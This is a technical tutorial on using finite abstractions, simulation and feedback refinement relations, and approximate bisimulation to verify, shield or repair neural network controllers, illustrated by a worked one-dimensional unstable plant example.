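# Verifying neural controllers with finite abstractions and symbolic control tools

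## Background: a neural network in a control loop, and control by finite models

Symbolic control is a branch of control engineering that produces controllers together with a proof that they meet their specification. A physical system has infinitely many possible states, so checking them one by one is impossible. Symbolic control instead replaces the system with a finite graph whose nodes stand for small regions of states, solves the control problem on the graph, and translates the solution back to the real system. The result is usually a new controller that is in effect a large lookup table. Engineers can also use the same graphs to check an existing controller, such as a trained neural network, and to correct it where the check fails.

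*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical fields in which neural controllers are now common. Part of their appeal is that a network can learn to optimize soft goals such as passenger comfort or energy use (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*). But reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding good behavior, gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*).

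### The sampled loop

The *plant* is the physical system being controlled. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as the gap between two cars and their speeds, and a differential equation describes how the state changes under a control input u. The *policy* π maps the state to an input. A digital policy runs in periods of fixed length. In each period, a sensor measures the state, a computer evaluates the policy once, and an actuator holds the resulting input constant until the next measurement (a "zero-order hold"). The plant and policy together form the *closed loop*.

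The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) documents a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Its benchmarks give a sense of the scale of the controllers involved. One is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons and a control period of 0.1 seconds. Another, which steers a spacecraft toward a docking partner, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a control period of one second.

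A plant observed only at the sampling instants can be modeled as a *transition system*: a set of states X, a set of inputs U, and a transition function F that maps a state and an input to the set of possible next states, so that x(t+1) ∈ F(x(t), u(t)). F returns a set because wind, sensor noise or an imprecise model can make several next states possible. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015) adopt this form in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* because it covers disturbances and other kinds of uncertainty in one notation. The form also fits finite graphs, so the plant and its finite model are objects of the same type.

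Sampling misses what happens between samples. For example, a car can be clear of an obstacle at two consecutive samples but hit it in between. Kresse and colleagues therefore compute both the set of next states and a "tube" that encloses every state the plant passes through on the way.

The policies are mostly feed-forward networks. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network this function is relu(z) = max(0, z), so the network's output is piecewise linear in the state.

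### A running example

A plant with a single state variable is enough to show most of what follows:

x⁺ = 1.6x + u, with u in [−1, 1].

Here x⁺ is the state one step after x. With u = 0 the state grows by 60 percent per step, so the plant is unstable and needs constant correction. The safe set is [−2, 2], and a grid divides it into eight cells of width 0.5. The plant has no disturbance. It is defined only in discrete time, so there is no behavior between samples to check.

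The policy pushes back in proportion to the state, within the limits of the actuator: π(x) = −kx, clipped to [−1, 1]. A network with two ReLU units computes exactly this function:

π(x) = 1 − relu(kx + 1) + relu(kx − 1).

If kx is between −1 and 1, only the first unit is active and the output is 1 − (kx + 1) = −kx. If kx is below −1, both units return zero and the output is 1. If kx is above 1, both are active and the output is −1.

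The good policy has k = 1. For |x| ≤ 1 the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.6x, so the state shrinks toward zero, and for larger |x| the input is at its limit. The bad policy has k = 0.5. Inside the safe set, −0.5x never reaches the input limits, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.1x and the state eventually leaves the set unless it starts at exactly zero.

Some states are beyond the help of any policy. Suppose x > 5/3. The strongest available push is u = −1, so x⁺ ≥ 1.6x − 1 whatever the policy does. Since 1.6 · 5/3 − 1 = 5/3, subtracting 5/3 from both sides gives

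x⁺ − 5/3 ≥ 1.6 (x − 5/3).

The excess over 5/3 grows at least 1.6-fold per step, so the state passes 2 after finitely many steps. By symmetry, the same holds below −5/3. The good policy keeps every state with |x| ≤ 5/3 inside that interval forever, because for 1 < x ≤ 5/3 the next state 1.6x − 1 is no larger than x, and once |x| ≤ 1 the state shrinks.

| Step | k = 1, start 1.6 | k = 1, start 1.7 | k = 0.5, start 1.6 |
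|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.600 | 1.700 | 1.600 |
| 1 | 1.560 | 1.720 | 1.760 |
| 2 | 1.496 | 1.752 | 1.936 |
| 3 | 1.394 | 1.803 | 2.130 (out) |
| 4 | 1.230 | 1.885 | |
| 5 | 0.968 | 2.016 (out) | |

The interval [−5/3, 5/3] is a *controlled invariant* set. Liu, Yang and Ozay (2020), in *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, define a set C inside the safe set as controlled invariant if every state in C has some input that keeps the next state in C under every disturbance. The union of all such sets is also controlled invariant, so there is a largest one. A standard iteration for computing it starts with V₀, the whole safe set, and defines Vₖ₊₁ as the set of safe states from which some input leads into Vₖ whatever the disturbance. Vₖ therefore contains exactly the states that a suitable policy can keep safe for at least k steps. In the example,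 the half-widths of these sets are 2, 1.875, 1.797, 1.748 and so on. The gap to 5/3 after k steps is (1/3)/1.6ᵏ, so the iteration converges to the largest controlled invariant set but doesn't reach it in finitely many steps.

The actuator sets this limit, and moving the walls from 2 to 10 would not change it. In *Null Controllability*, Hu and Lin (2001) study the same effect through the set of states that bounded inputs can steer to the origin. In the example, that set is the open interval (−5/3, 5/3), because at 5/3 full force only holds the state in place. The endpoints fall inside the outermost grid cells, so an answer made of whole cells can cover at most [−1.5, 1.5].

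### Safety for all time

The goal is to prove that the closed loop never enters the unsafe set. This means that for every allowed initial state x(0) and every disturbance, x(t) stays outside the unsafe set for all t = 0, 1, 2, …. Most plants have no natural time limit. Teuber and colleagues give the example of cruise control, which must be safe however long the trip lasts, and observe that existing time-bounded guarantees cover seconds, not minutes or hours.

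Simulation cannot establish such a property, because it tries only finitely many starting states for finitely many steps. Under the bad policy, a run from x = 0.01 leaves the safe set only on the 56th step, and a run from exactly zero never leaves. Simulation is better at refuting safety, but simulated violations still call for some caution. CORA, one of the tools in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, first searches for violations with random runs, then recomputes any violating run with a rigorous set-based method before counting it as a counterexample.

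Reachability analysis removes the first weakness. It starts from a whole set of initial states, computes a set that encloses all their successors, and repeats. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, every trajectory is safe up to the last step computed. The guarantee still covers only a finite horizon. For the bad policy with initial set [−0.1, 0.1] and a horizon of 30 steps, the largest reachable value is 0.1 · 1.1³⁰, about 1.74. The policy is therefore correctly certified as safe for those 30 steps, but two steps later the state can be outside the safe set. All 12 benchmarks of the 2026 competition have finite-horizon specifications, and the longest window is 40 seconds.

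A longer horizon has limited benefit because the enclosures are rarely exact and slack from each step carries over to the next. Suppose a tool analyzes the good policy crudely, bounding the terms 1.6x and u separately and adding the bounds, which ignores that u always opposes x. From [−0.1, 0.1] it obtains half-widths of 0.26, 0.68, 1.76 and then 3.81, far outside the safe set after four steps, while the true state has shrunk to about 0.013. Serious tools track the dependence between state and input, and Akinwande and colleagues built theirs to preserve it across time steps, but some slack usually remains. On the docking benchmark, simulations looked stable, but the reachable set that CORA computed exploded and the tool returned no verdict. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that a higher sampling frequency generally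 improves control but shrinks the region that tools can prove safe, since the same stretch of time contains more steps and each adds error.

Reachability analysis can prove safety for an infinite horizon. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, concludes that closed-loop verifiers of this type are fundamentally limited to finite horizons, which is too strong as a claim about reachability analysis in general. Kresse and colleagues certify infinite-horizon safety whenever the set computed at some step lies inside the previous step's set and no set so far has touched the unsafe set, because no new states can appear after that. The good policy passes this test immediately from [−1, 1], whose successor set is [−0.6, 0.6]. The bad policy never passes it from any interval around zero, because each set is larger than the last. An earlier paper, *Verifying Reinforcement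 Learning up to Infinity*, introduced the first method for proving time-unbounded safety of neural controllers, also by finding an enclosure that is both safe and invariant. Such a proof also shows whether the policy generalizes beyond the length of its training episodes.

The difficulty is getting the sets to stop changing. Sets of real numbers may keep growing forever, just as the iteration toward 5/3 keeps moving inward. A finite grid has only finitely many sets of cells, so a collection of cells that can only grow, or only shrink, must eventually stop changing. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues rely on this when they build a graph of cells and follow its edges until they find no new cells.

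### Control by a finite model

Symbolic control is based on the same observation. Reissig and colleagues describe three steps: building a finite model, solving the control problem on it, and refining the solution into a controller for the plant.

The first step divides the state space into *cells*, usually boxes of a regular grid, and selects a finite list of inputs. A *quantizer* Q maps each state to the cell that contains it. In the example, Q(0.7) is the cell from 0.5 to 1. For each cell and each input, a program computes a set that contains every state the plant can reach in one step from the cell, and draws an edge to every cell that this set touches. The result is a *finite abstraction*, or symbolic model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, defines it as a model in which each discrete state corresponds to a set of continuous states. One cell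 and one input usually lead to several cells, even when the plant is deterministic, because the state could be anywhere in the cell.

The second step treats the graph as a two-player game. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), the players take turns. The controller picks an input at each cell, and the opponent then picks one of the successor cells. The opponent's choice represents both the disturbance and the unknown position within the cell. For safety, the controller wins from a cell if it can avoid unsafe cells forever, whatever the opponent picks. The cells from which it wins form the *winning set*. The iteration for controlled invariant sets finds this set, with sets of cells in place of intervals, and the tools Pessoa and SCOTS automate the work.

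The third step is the simplest to run. At each sample the controller measures x, looks up the cell Q(x) in a table and applies the input stored there. *CSymPlan* (2026) uses this scheme for robot arms with many joints, connecting plant and abstraction by a quantizer and computing the controller with fixed-point algorithms. Whether the guarantee also holds for the plant depends on how the two models are related. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, stresses that an abstract model must have a definite relation to the concrete one, not merely approximate it. Abate also identifies the main drawback of abstraction as the number of cells, which explodes as the system grows. The alternative is a certificate, a single function of the state whose properties prove that the system meets the specification without any graph.

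### Synthesis, verification and three uses

In the procedure just described, called *synthesis*, the tool can choose the inputs. Reissig and colleagues contrast it with the common practice of designing a controller first and verifying it afterwards, where the engineer must find the fault and try again if a check fails. They treat this rework as an argument for synthesis. With a trained network, however, the design already exists, and it may embody goals such as comfort that are hard to write as a specification.

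*Verification* takes the policy as given. Synthesis checks whether each state in a set has *some* input whose every outcome stays in the set, whereas verification checks this only for the input the policy chooses, π(x). This removes the controller's choice from the graph, leaving only the edges that match the network's outputs. The task is then to find out whether any path along those edges leads to an unsafe cell. In the example, synthesis can succeed on all of [−5/3, 5/3], but the bad policy is safe only when it starts at zero. At x = 1, it outputs −0.5 although −1 is available. A network that reads the exact state complicates verification because it can produce many inputs within one cell. On the cell from 0.5 to 1, the good policy outputs every value between −0.5 and −1.

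We can therefore use a finite abstraction to *verify*, *shield* or *repair* an existing network. Verifying it means proving that the closed loop is safe from a stated set of initial states. Shielding it means adding a run-time component that replaces dangerous control inputs and lets the others through. Repairing it means changing the controller itself until it passes verification.

Shielding and repair need the winning set, because a check of the next state alone can miss a failure until it is too late to prevent. Kresse and colleagues describe a car that has not hit anything yet but is already too fast for braking to prevent a collision. In the running example, the input −0.1 takes the state from x = 1.2 to 1.82, which is inside the safe set, so a filter that looks one step ahead would allow it. But 1.82 is beyond 5/3, so even at full force the state then moves to 1.91 and leaves the safe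 set at 2.06. The last chance to prevent this was at 1.2. Retraining the network instead would alter the policy everywhere and may introduce new failures.

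## When a finite model may stand in for the real system

A program computes the winning set on a graph, and the result holds for the plant only if the graph accounts for every step the plant can take. How closely the two must match depends on what the controller measures and whether its inputs are already fixed. A relation R between plant states and cells expresses the match. (x, q) belongs to R if cell q may represent state x, and R(x) is the set of all such cells. In the running example, (x, q) belongs to R if x lies in q. Each cell includes its left endpoint but not its right one, except that the last cell also includes 2, so no state lies in two cells. One extra node represents all states outside [−2, 2].

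### A fixed policy: simulation

Once the policy is fixed, the closed loop has no free input. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, study a loop of this kind, a robot whose network turns laser-scanner images into control inputs. They build a finite graph with a *simulation relation* from the loop to the graph, which requires two things:

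- Every state x has at least one cell q with (x, q) ∈ R.
- If (x, q) ∈ R and the loop moves from x to x′, the graph has an edge from q to some cell q′ with (x′, q′) ∈ R.

In plain terms, the graph has a path for everything the loop can do. It may also have paths that no real trajectory follows.

Safety carries over from the graph to the loop if it is also true that every cell that may represent an unsafe state is labeled "unsafe" and no path from a cell of an initial state reaches a cell with that label. Take any trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2), … of the loop, and let q(0) be a cell of the initial state x(0). Since the loop moves from x(0) to x(1), the graph has an edge from q(0) to a cell q(1) of x(1). Repeating this step gives a path with a cell for every state in the trajectory. If some x(t) were unsafe, q(t) would be labeled "unsafe" and reachable from q(0), which contradicts the condition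 on paths. This holds for every t, so a finite search of the graph proves safety for all time.

In the running example, the good policy (k = 1) maps the cell from 0 to 0.5 into the interval from 0 to 0.3, the cell from 0.5 to 1 into 0.3 to 0.6, and the cell from 1 to 1.5 into 0.6 to 1.4. By symmetry, no edge leads out of the six cells between −1.5 and 1.5, so every trajectory that starts in them stays safe forever. The outermost cell, from 1.5 to 2, maps to values between 1.4 and 2.2, so it has an edge to the outside. The argument therefore does not prove that the trajectory starting at 1.6 is safe, although it is.

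Safety is a statement about all trajectories, so extra paths in the graph can prevent a proof of safety but cannot make an unsafe loop pass. The graph cannot prove that the loop *can* reach a desired place, because the only path there might be one that no real trajectory follows.

### Free inputs: alternating simulation

Synthesis and shielding leave the input open, so the relation has to treat the controller's choices differently from the disturbance's. If the abstraction offers a useful move, the plant must be able to imitate it. If the plant can produce an outcome, the abstraction must include it. Write F₁ for the plant's transition function and F₂ for the abstraction's. R is an *alternating simulation relation* if, for every (x, q) ∈ R:

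for every input v available at q, there is an input u available at x, such that for every x′ ∈ F₁(x, u), there is a q′ ∈ F₂(q, v) with (x′, q′) ∈ R.

The name reflects the alternation between "for every" and "there is". Calbert, Mattenet and colleagues (2024) explain in *Memoryless concretization relation* that, under this condition, any controller for the abstraction is guaranteed to have a counterpart for the plant. The difficulty is what that counterpart needs at run time. Reissig and colleagues identify two defects, both of which come from the relation itself rather than from any particular way of building the controller.

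The *state-information problem* is that choosing the plant input that matches an abstract input may require knowing the plant's exact state. One published counterexample has a plant with three states, 1, 2 and 3, and two inputs, 0 and 1. Suppose the controller should bring the plant to state 1 in one step. Input 1 does this from state 2, and input 0 does it from state 3. In each case, the other input leaves the state unchanged. The abstraction merges states 2 and 3 into one cell, from which input 0 leads to state 1. Alternating simulation holds because each of the two states has *some* input that imitates the abstract move. But a controller that receives only the cell must apply the same input in both states, and in one of them the plant stays where it is, a step the abstraction doesn't contain.

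The *refinement-complexity problem* arises when cells overlap, so that a state can belong to several cells. Alternating simulation requires only one of a successor's cells to be among the abstract successors. To find that cell, the controller for the real system has to run the abstraction alongside the plant, so it must contain the whole graph. Reissig and colleagues note that such a graph can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

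Calbert and colleagues give a five-state example of what can go wrong without this bookkeeping. The plant must go from state 1 to state 5 and avoid state 3. It first moves to state 2, which belongs to two cells, b and c, but the graph has an edge only to b. A controller that works from b translates the planned move into the input that leads to state 5, but one that works from c translates it into the input that leads to state 3. A controller can rule out c if it stores the previous cell, but not if it only looks up the current state.

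Approximate bisimulation, a two-way matching up to a fixed distance, does not remove either defect: both counterexamples by Reissig and colleagues satisfy it too.

### Control through a quantizer: feedback refinement

The remedy is a stricter relation. Let U₁(x) be the inputs for which the plant has a next state from x, and U₂(q) the inputs for which the abstraction has an edge from q. The abstraction's inputs must all be inputs of the plant, and every state must have at least one cell. Then R is a *feedback refinement relation* if, for every (x, q) ∈ R:

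1. U₂(q) ⊆ U₁(x), and
2. R(F₁(x, u)) ⊆ F₂(q, u) for every u ∈ U₂(q).

In words, every input allowed in a cell is allowed at each of its states, and the abstract successors include every cell that may represent a real successor. The plant and the abstraction now use the same input u, so the controller doesn't need the exact state to convert an abstract input into a plant input. Because the abstraction includes all cells that may represent a successor, the controller can use whichever one the quantizer reports, without storing any history.

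Condition 1 matters when the plant has no next state under some input, for instance because the solution of its differential equation grows without bound before the next sample. The running example has no such inputs. The usual construction, with an edge to every cell that the reachable set touches, satisfies condition 2. For the cell from 0.5 to 1 and u = −0.5, the successors lie between 0.3 and 1.1, so the graph needs edges to three cells. Leaving out any of these edges would break the relation. Extra edges preserve it, so tools may compute enclosing sets (for example from growth bounds) instead of exact ones.

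For the safety argument, let W be the winning set. For each cell q in W, let C(q) be a non-empty set of inputs from U₂(q), each of which leads only to cells in W. Assume that the quantizer's first output is a cell in W.

1. At each sample, the quantizer reports a cell q of the current state, and the controller applies some u from C(q).
2. By condition 1, the plant has a next state under u.
3. By condition 2, every cell the quantizer can report for that next state is in F₂(q, u).
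4. All cells in F₂(q, u) are in W, so the next reported cell is in W and the argument repeats.
5. No cell in W represents an unsafe state, so the plant is safe at every sample.

Under alternating simulation, step 2 could fail because the plant may need an input other than u, and step 3 could fail because the reported cell may not be in F₂(q, u).

The argument works for every choice from C(q). *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states that a table giving a set of permitted inputs for each cell, combined with a quantizer that looks up the cell of the current state, is a safety controller for the plant. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) uses the same combination for optimal control. A shield needs this freedom of choice because it lets a network select among the permitted inputs.

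Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse: if *every* controller designed on the abstraction produces only runs that the abstraction contains when connected to the plant through the quantizer, then R must be a feedback refinement relation. Condition 2 is necessary because, if it fails, there is some input u under which the plant can move from a state in q to a state in q′, but the graph has no such edge. A controller that allows u in q can then produce a step that is absent from the abstraction, and any guarantee that relied on its absence is void. A particular controller may be safe under a weaker relation, but an engineer who wants one abstraction to serve for all specifications needs a feedback refinement relation.

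The same relation can account for sensor errors, but this can shrink the winning set. Near a cell boundary, a noisy sensor may report either neighbor, so R must pair a state with every cell the quantizer might report for it. Suppose the sensor in the running example can be off by 0.05. A true state of 1.54 can then read as 1.49, in the cell from 1 to 1.5. Full force takes the state to 1.464, which can read as 1.51, in the outermost cell. That cell is not in the winning set, because it also contains states such as 1.9, from which no input can keep the system safe. The cell from 1 to 1.5 must therefore be removed as well, and the winning set shrinks from [−1.5, 1.5] to [−1, 1]. Keeping the exact quantizer and adding the measurement error to the plant's transitions instead can produce a controller that fails, as Reissig and colleagues show with a four-state example.

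### A network that reads the exact state

A neural policy normally reads the exact state, or a measurement much finer than the grid. One could therefore object that a theory of controllers that receive only a cell does not apply to it. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024) give this objection a formal basis in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*. They observe that feedback refinement restricts the resulting controllers to piecewise constant ones, whose control inputs depend only on the cell. A neural policy is not of this kind, since its output can vary within a cell.

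A finite model can be used to verify a neural controller even when the controller reads the exact state. Ordinary simulation relates the steps of the closed loop to those of the finite model and places no condition on what the controller reads. Sun and colleagues, for example, verify a network that processes laser distances, which depend on the robot's exact position. They start with an edge between every pair of cells and remove one only when a solver proves that the network cannot drive the robot from the first cell to the second. The simulation relation therefore holds whatever the network computes, although using the exact state makes the edges harder to calculate.

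A cruder method stays within feedback refinement by treating the variation in the policy's output inside a cell as an input disturbance, which the framework of Reissig and colleagues permits. On the cell from 0.5 to 1, the good policy's output ranges from −1 to −0.5. If the input can take any value in that range, whatever the state, the successors lie between −0.2 and 1.1 and touch four cells. The real closed loop reaches only 0.3 to 0.6, which touches two cells. The coarser result is still enough to prove safety here, because all four cells lie between −1.5 and 1.5.

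A shield also keeps its guarantee when the network uses the exact state to choose an input, as long as the shield applies that input only if it belongs to C(q). The table already permits every run that results. However, the check has to cover the input the plant receives. If the abstraction contains only a short list of inputs, a network output that falls between two of them is not yet certified.

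Checking a network's output at only one point in each cell does not verify the network for the real system. A network might output −1 at 1.25, the center of a cell, and 0 at 1.4, in the same cell. An input of −1 would work throughout the cell, but the network's output of 0 at 1.4 takes the plant to 2.24, outside the safe set.

Designers can also change the network to fit the theory. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) inserts an "abstraction layer" between the input and the first hidden layer, so the rest of the network receives the same input for every state in a cell. Ordinary training algorithms still work with that layer's parameters frozen. Because the network has one output per cell, checking that output covers every state in the cell.

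### Which controller each relation permits

The *memoryless concretization relation* of Calbert and colleagues lies between alternating simulation and feedback refinement. Like feedback refinement, it requires the abstract successors to include every cell related to a possible successor of the plant, but it allows the plant's input to differ from the abstract one and to depend on the exact state. Formally, for every (x, q) ∈ R and every v ∈ U₂(q), some u ∈ U₁(x) must satisfy R(F₁(x, u)) ⊆ F₂(q, v). An abstract input can therefore represent a local rule, such as a linear function of x, instead of a fixed value. The controller needs the current state but no memory of earlier ones.

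Letting the input vary with the state inside a cell helps most with unstable plants. In the running example, any fixed input stretches a cell of width 0.5 to a width of 0.8, so every cell has at least two successors. The rule u = 0.25 − 1.6x sends the whole cell from 0 to 0.5 to the single point 0.25, using inputs between −0.55 and 0.25. In an example from Calbert and colleagues, a solution exists only if the input can vary within a cell. The plant x⁺ = x + u must reach exactly zero, and the only cells are the negative numbers, zero, and the positive numbers. Some states never reach zero if each cell has one fixed input, but the rule u = −x brings every state there in one step.

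*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) uses a similar idea, but labels the edges of the graph with sets of affine functions of the state. For each cell, the method determines which of these sets are safe. A network is safe if it computes a function from a safe set in every cell, even though it reads the exact state. The training procedure adjusts the weights to enforce this condition.

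Calbert, Girard and Jungers classify five relations by the controller that each makes possible. Two are new. Under a *predictive* relation, the controller selects an input and uses it to determine the next cell before applying the input. Under a *feedforward* relation, the designer can plan the sequence of cells in advance, and the controller uses feedback to follow it.

| Relation | Needs the exact state | Stores the abstract state | What the controller does at each step |
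|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating simulation | yes | yes | finds a cell of the new state that matches an edge of the graph |
| Predictive | yes | yes | selects the input, then determines the next cell before applying that input |
| Feedforward | yes | yes | follows the planned sequence of cells |
| Memoryless concretization | yes | no | applies the local rule stored for the cell |
| Feedback refinement | no | no | applies the input stored for the cell |

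For each row, they prove that the relation holds exactly when the corresponding architecture works for every abstract controller. The proof treats the plant and the component that translates abstract inputs into real ones as a single system, and shows that this system always has a feedback refinement relation to the abstraction. The result by Reissig, Weber and Rungger then applies to all five rows.

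If cells do not overlap, alternating simulation and memoryless concretization coincide, and the refinement-complexity problem disappears. With overlapping cells, a simpler controller requires a graph with more edges. In a two-dimensional example by Calbert and colleagues, one abstract move needs four successor cells under alternating simulation, just enough to cover the reachable set, but memoryless concretization needs all 15 cells that intersect the set. Each additional successor gives the opponent another move in the safety game, so a problem that is solvable on the smaller graph may be unsolvable on the larger one. *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations* (2026) loosens the approximate versions of these relations for continuous-time plants, because the existing conditions are conservative and limit how well the resulting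 controllers perform.

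## Approximate bisimulation and what it requires of a neural loop

With ordinary simulation, a failed safety check is ambiguous, because the unsafe path in the model may not match any real trajectory. *Approximate bisimulation* removes this ambiguity up to a fixed distance ε, the *precision*. Every real trajectory stays within ε of some path in the model, and every path in the model stays within ε of some real trajectory. In general, this guarantee is possible only if nearby trajectories converge, and whether they converge in a neural loop depends on the network.

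### Matching in both directions

Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, use grid points as model states instead of cells, so that a real state x and a model state q have a distance |x − q|. With several state variables, this is the largest difference in any one of them. A relation R is an *ε-approximate bisimulation relation* if, for every (x, q) ∈ R:

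1. |x − q| ≤ ε.
2. For every step of the plant from x to some x′, the model has a step from q to some q′ with (x′, q′) ∈ R.
3. For every step of the model from q to some q′, the plant has a step from x to some x′ with (x′, q′) ∈ R.

Every state on either side must also have at least one partner. Conditions 1 and 2 alone give an approximate version of simulation. Condition 3 rules out model paths that have no counterpart in the real system. The two matching steps may use different inputs here. *CoSyMA* (Mouelhi, Girard and Gössler, 2012), which describes a synthesis tool of that name, requires the same input on both sides.

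For a closed loop with a fixed policy, a program can search the model from every partner of an allowed initial state. If all paths stay at least ε inside the safe set, the loop is safe by condition 2. If some path goes more than ε outside, then by condition 3 a real trajectory also leaves the safe set, so the policy is unsafe. The check is inconclusive only if the worst path comes within ε of the boundary.

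Approximate bisimulation helps synthesis in the same way. Pola and colleagues point out that with one-way simulation, the lack of a controller for the model does not imply that the plant has none. With approximate bisimulation, a controller exists for the plant if and only if one exists for the model, again up to ε. In *Symbolic Control of Stochastic Systems via Approximately Bisimilar Finite Abstractions*, Zamani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2013) prove a similar equivalence for plants with random noise. For plants with disturbances, *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) uses an alternating version of approximate bisimulation, because strategies found through the plain version do not transfer robustly. A controller that receives only the cell still needs a feedback refinement relation.

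### The precision formula

Ordinary stability means that trajectories approach an equilibrium. *Incremental* stability compares any two trajectories with each other. A system is incrementally globally asymptotically stable (δ-GAS) if two trajectories x(t) and y(t) under the same input satisfy

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − y(0)|, t),

where β increases with the initial distance and falls to zero as time passes. Incremental input-to-state stability (δ-ISS) also covers trajectories with different inputs u and v. It adds a term γ(‖u − v‖) to the right-hand side, where ‖u − v‖ is the largest difference between the inputs and γ grows from γ(0) = 0.

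For a δ-ISS plant whose input stays constant during each sampling period, Pola and colleagues prove that the plant and its model are ε-bisimilar whenever

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + η/2 ≤ ε.

Here τ is the sampling time, μ the spacing of the input grid and η the spacing of the state grid. β(ε, τ) bounds what remains of a distance ε after one period, γ(μ) bounds the effect of replacing the real input with a nearby one from the grid, and η/2 is the largest error from rounding the new state to a grid point. If x and q are at most ε apart before a step, their successors differ by at most the sum of these three terms, which is the left-hand side, so they are again at most ε apart. For the opposite direction, the plant uses the same input as the model. Because β(ε, τ) shrinks as τ grows, a long enough sampling period and fine enough grids can achieve any desired precision.

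Pola and colleagues apply the formula to a hanging pendulum with strong friction, for which they derive β(r, t) = 6.17·e^(−2.08t)·r and γ(r) = √(3.96r). With τ = 2 seconds, η = 0.4 and μ = 0.00015, the three terms are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2, which add up to just under ε = 0.25. The model has only 25 states, but it has 20,001 inputs because the square root in γ requires a very fine input grid. A simple graph search on the model produces a controller that switches between two periodic motions, and the real pendulum stays within 0.25 of the planned states at every sampling instant.

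Because of the factor 6.17, β(ε, t) starts at 6.17ε and takes about 0.9 seconds to fall below ε, so no grid, however fine, satisfies the formula at a sampling time of 0.1 seconds. Mouelhi and colleagues avoid this problem for switched systems, in which the controller chooses among a finite list of modes, by measuring the distance between two states with a *Lyapunov function* that decreases along every pair of trajectories from the start. A fine enough state grid then gives any desired precision. Short sampling times still need fine grids, because the trajectories have little time to converge between rounding errors. CoSyMA therefore uses several nested grids and explores the finer ones only where the coarsest one cannot meet the specification.

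### Dropping the stability assumption

Many plants are not incrementally stable. For example, two cars with the same speed and steering but different headings drive apart. The method in *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola and colleagues, 2010) requires only *incremental forward completeness*, which means that the distance between two trajectories must be bounded at each time, but the bound may grow over time.

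They still guarantee that the model simulates the plant with precision ε and that the plant can match every control move in the model, in the sense of alternating simulation. A controller found on the model therefore still works on the plant. But they no longer guarantee that if the model has no controller, the plant has none either.

The growth bound β now adds transitions to the model instead of limiting the precision. The model has an edge from q to every grid point within β(θ, τ) + γ(μ, τ) + η of the state the plant reaches from q. Here θ is a design parameter, and η ≤ ε ≤ θ. In the running example with a finite list of inputs, the γ term disappears. Setting ε, θ and η to 0.1 gives a radius of 1.6 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.26, so each input leads to five or six grid points instead of one.

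Zamani and colleagues tested the method on a vehicle with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. With precision and grid spacing both set to 0.2 and a sampling time of 0.3 seconds, the radius was about 0.48. Away from the edges of the grid, each input had between 64 and 125 successors. They built this finite model with the tool Pessoa, and the resulting controller steered the vehicle past several obstacles to its target, so synthesis can succeed without incremental stability.

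### How the policy changes the example

Pola and colleagues use the unstable system dx/dt = x to show that some systems have no approximately bisimilar model with countably many states, whatever the precision. Their argument also works for the plant in the running example, x⁺ = 1.6x + u, if its state can be any real number. There are more real numbers than model states, so two plant states x > y must be related to the same model state q. Suppose the plant applies u = 1 at x. The model must match this step with a step from q, and the plant must match that with a step from y. The two new plant states are then related to the same model state, and because no input exceeds 1, the distance between them is at least 1.6 times what it was. Repeating this eventually makes the distance larger than 2ε, which is impossible if both states are within ε of the same model state.

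The good policy changes this. On [−1, 1], the loop with k = 1 is x⁺ = 0.6x. Take the 21 grid points −1, −0.9, …, 1, and let the model move from q to the grid point nearest to 0.6q. The rounding error is at most 0.05. The formula has no input term, because the policy leaves no input to approximate, and it becomes

0.6ε + 0.05 ≤ ε, so ε ≥ 0.05/0.4 = 0.125.

The precision is 2.5 times the rounding error, because each step adds a new error and multiplies the old ones by 0.6, and 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5.

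| Step | Real loop | Model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.6 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.4 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.1 | 0.053 |

The model stays at 0.1 forever while the real state goes to zero, so the distance between them approaches 0.1, which is within ε = 0.125. A failed check on the model can now show that the real loop fails too. Suppose the state must be at most 0.2 two steps after starting at 1. The model is at 0.4, which exceeds the limit by 0.2. This is more than ε, so the real state must also exceed the limit. If the limit were 0.3, the model would exceed it by only 0.1 and the check would be inconclusive, even though the real state, 0.36, is over the limit.

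The bad policy gives a slope of 1.1, so 1.1ε plus any error is more than ε and the formula has no solution. With k = 0.61 the slope is 0.99 and the loop is stable, but ε is 100 times the rounding error. On this grid ε is 5, which is wider than the safe set.

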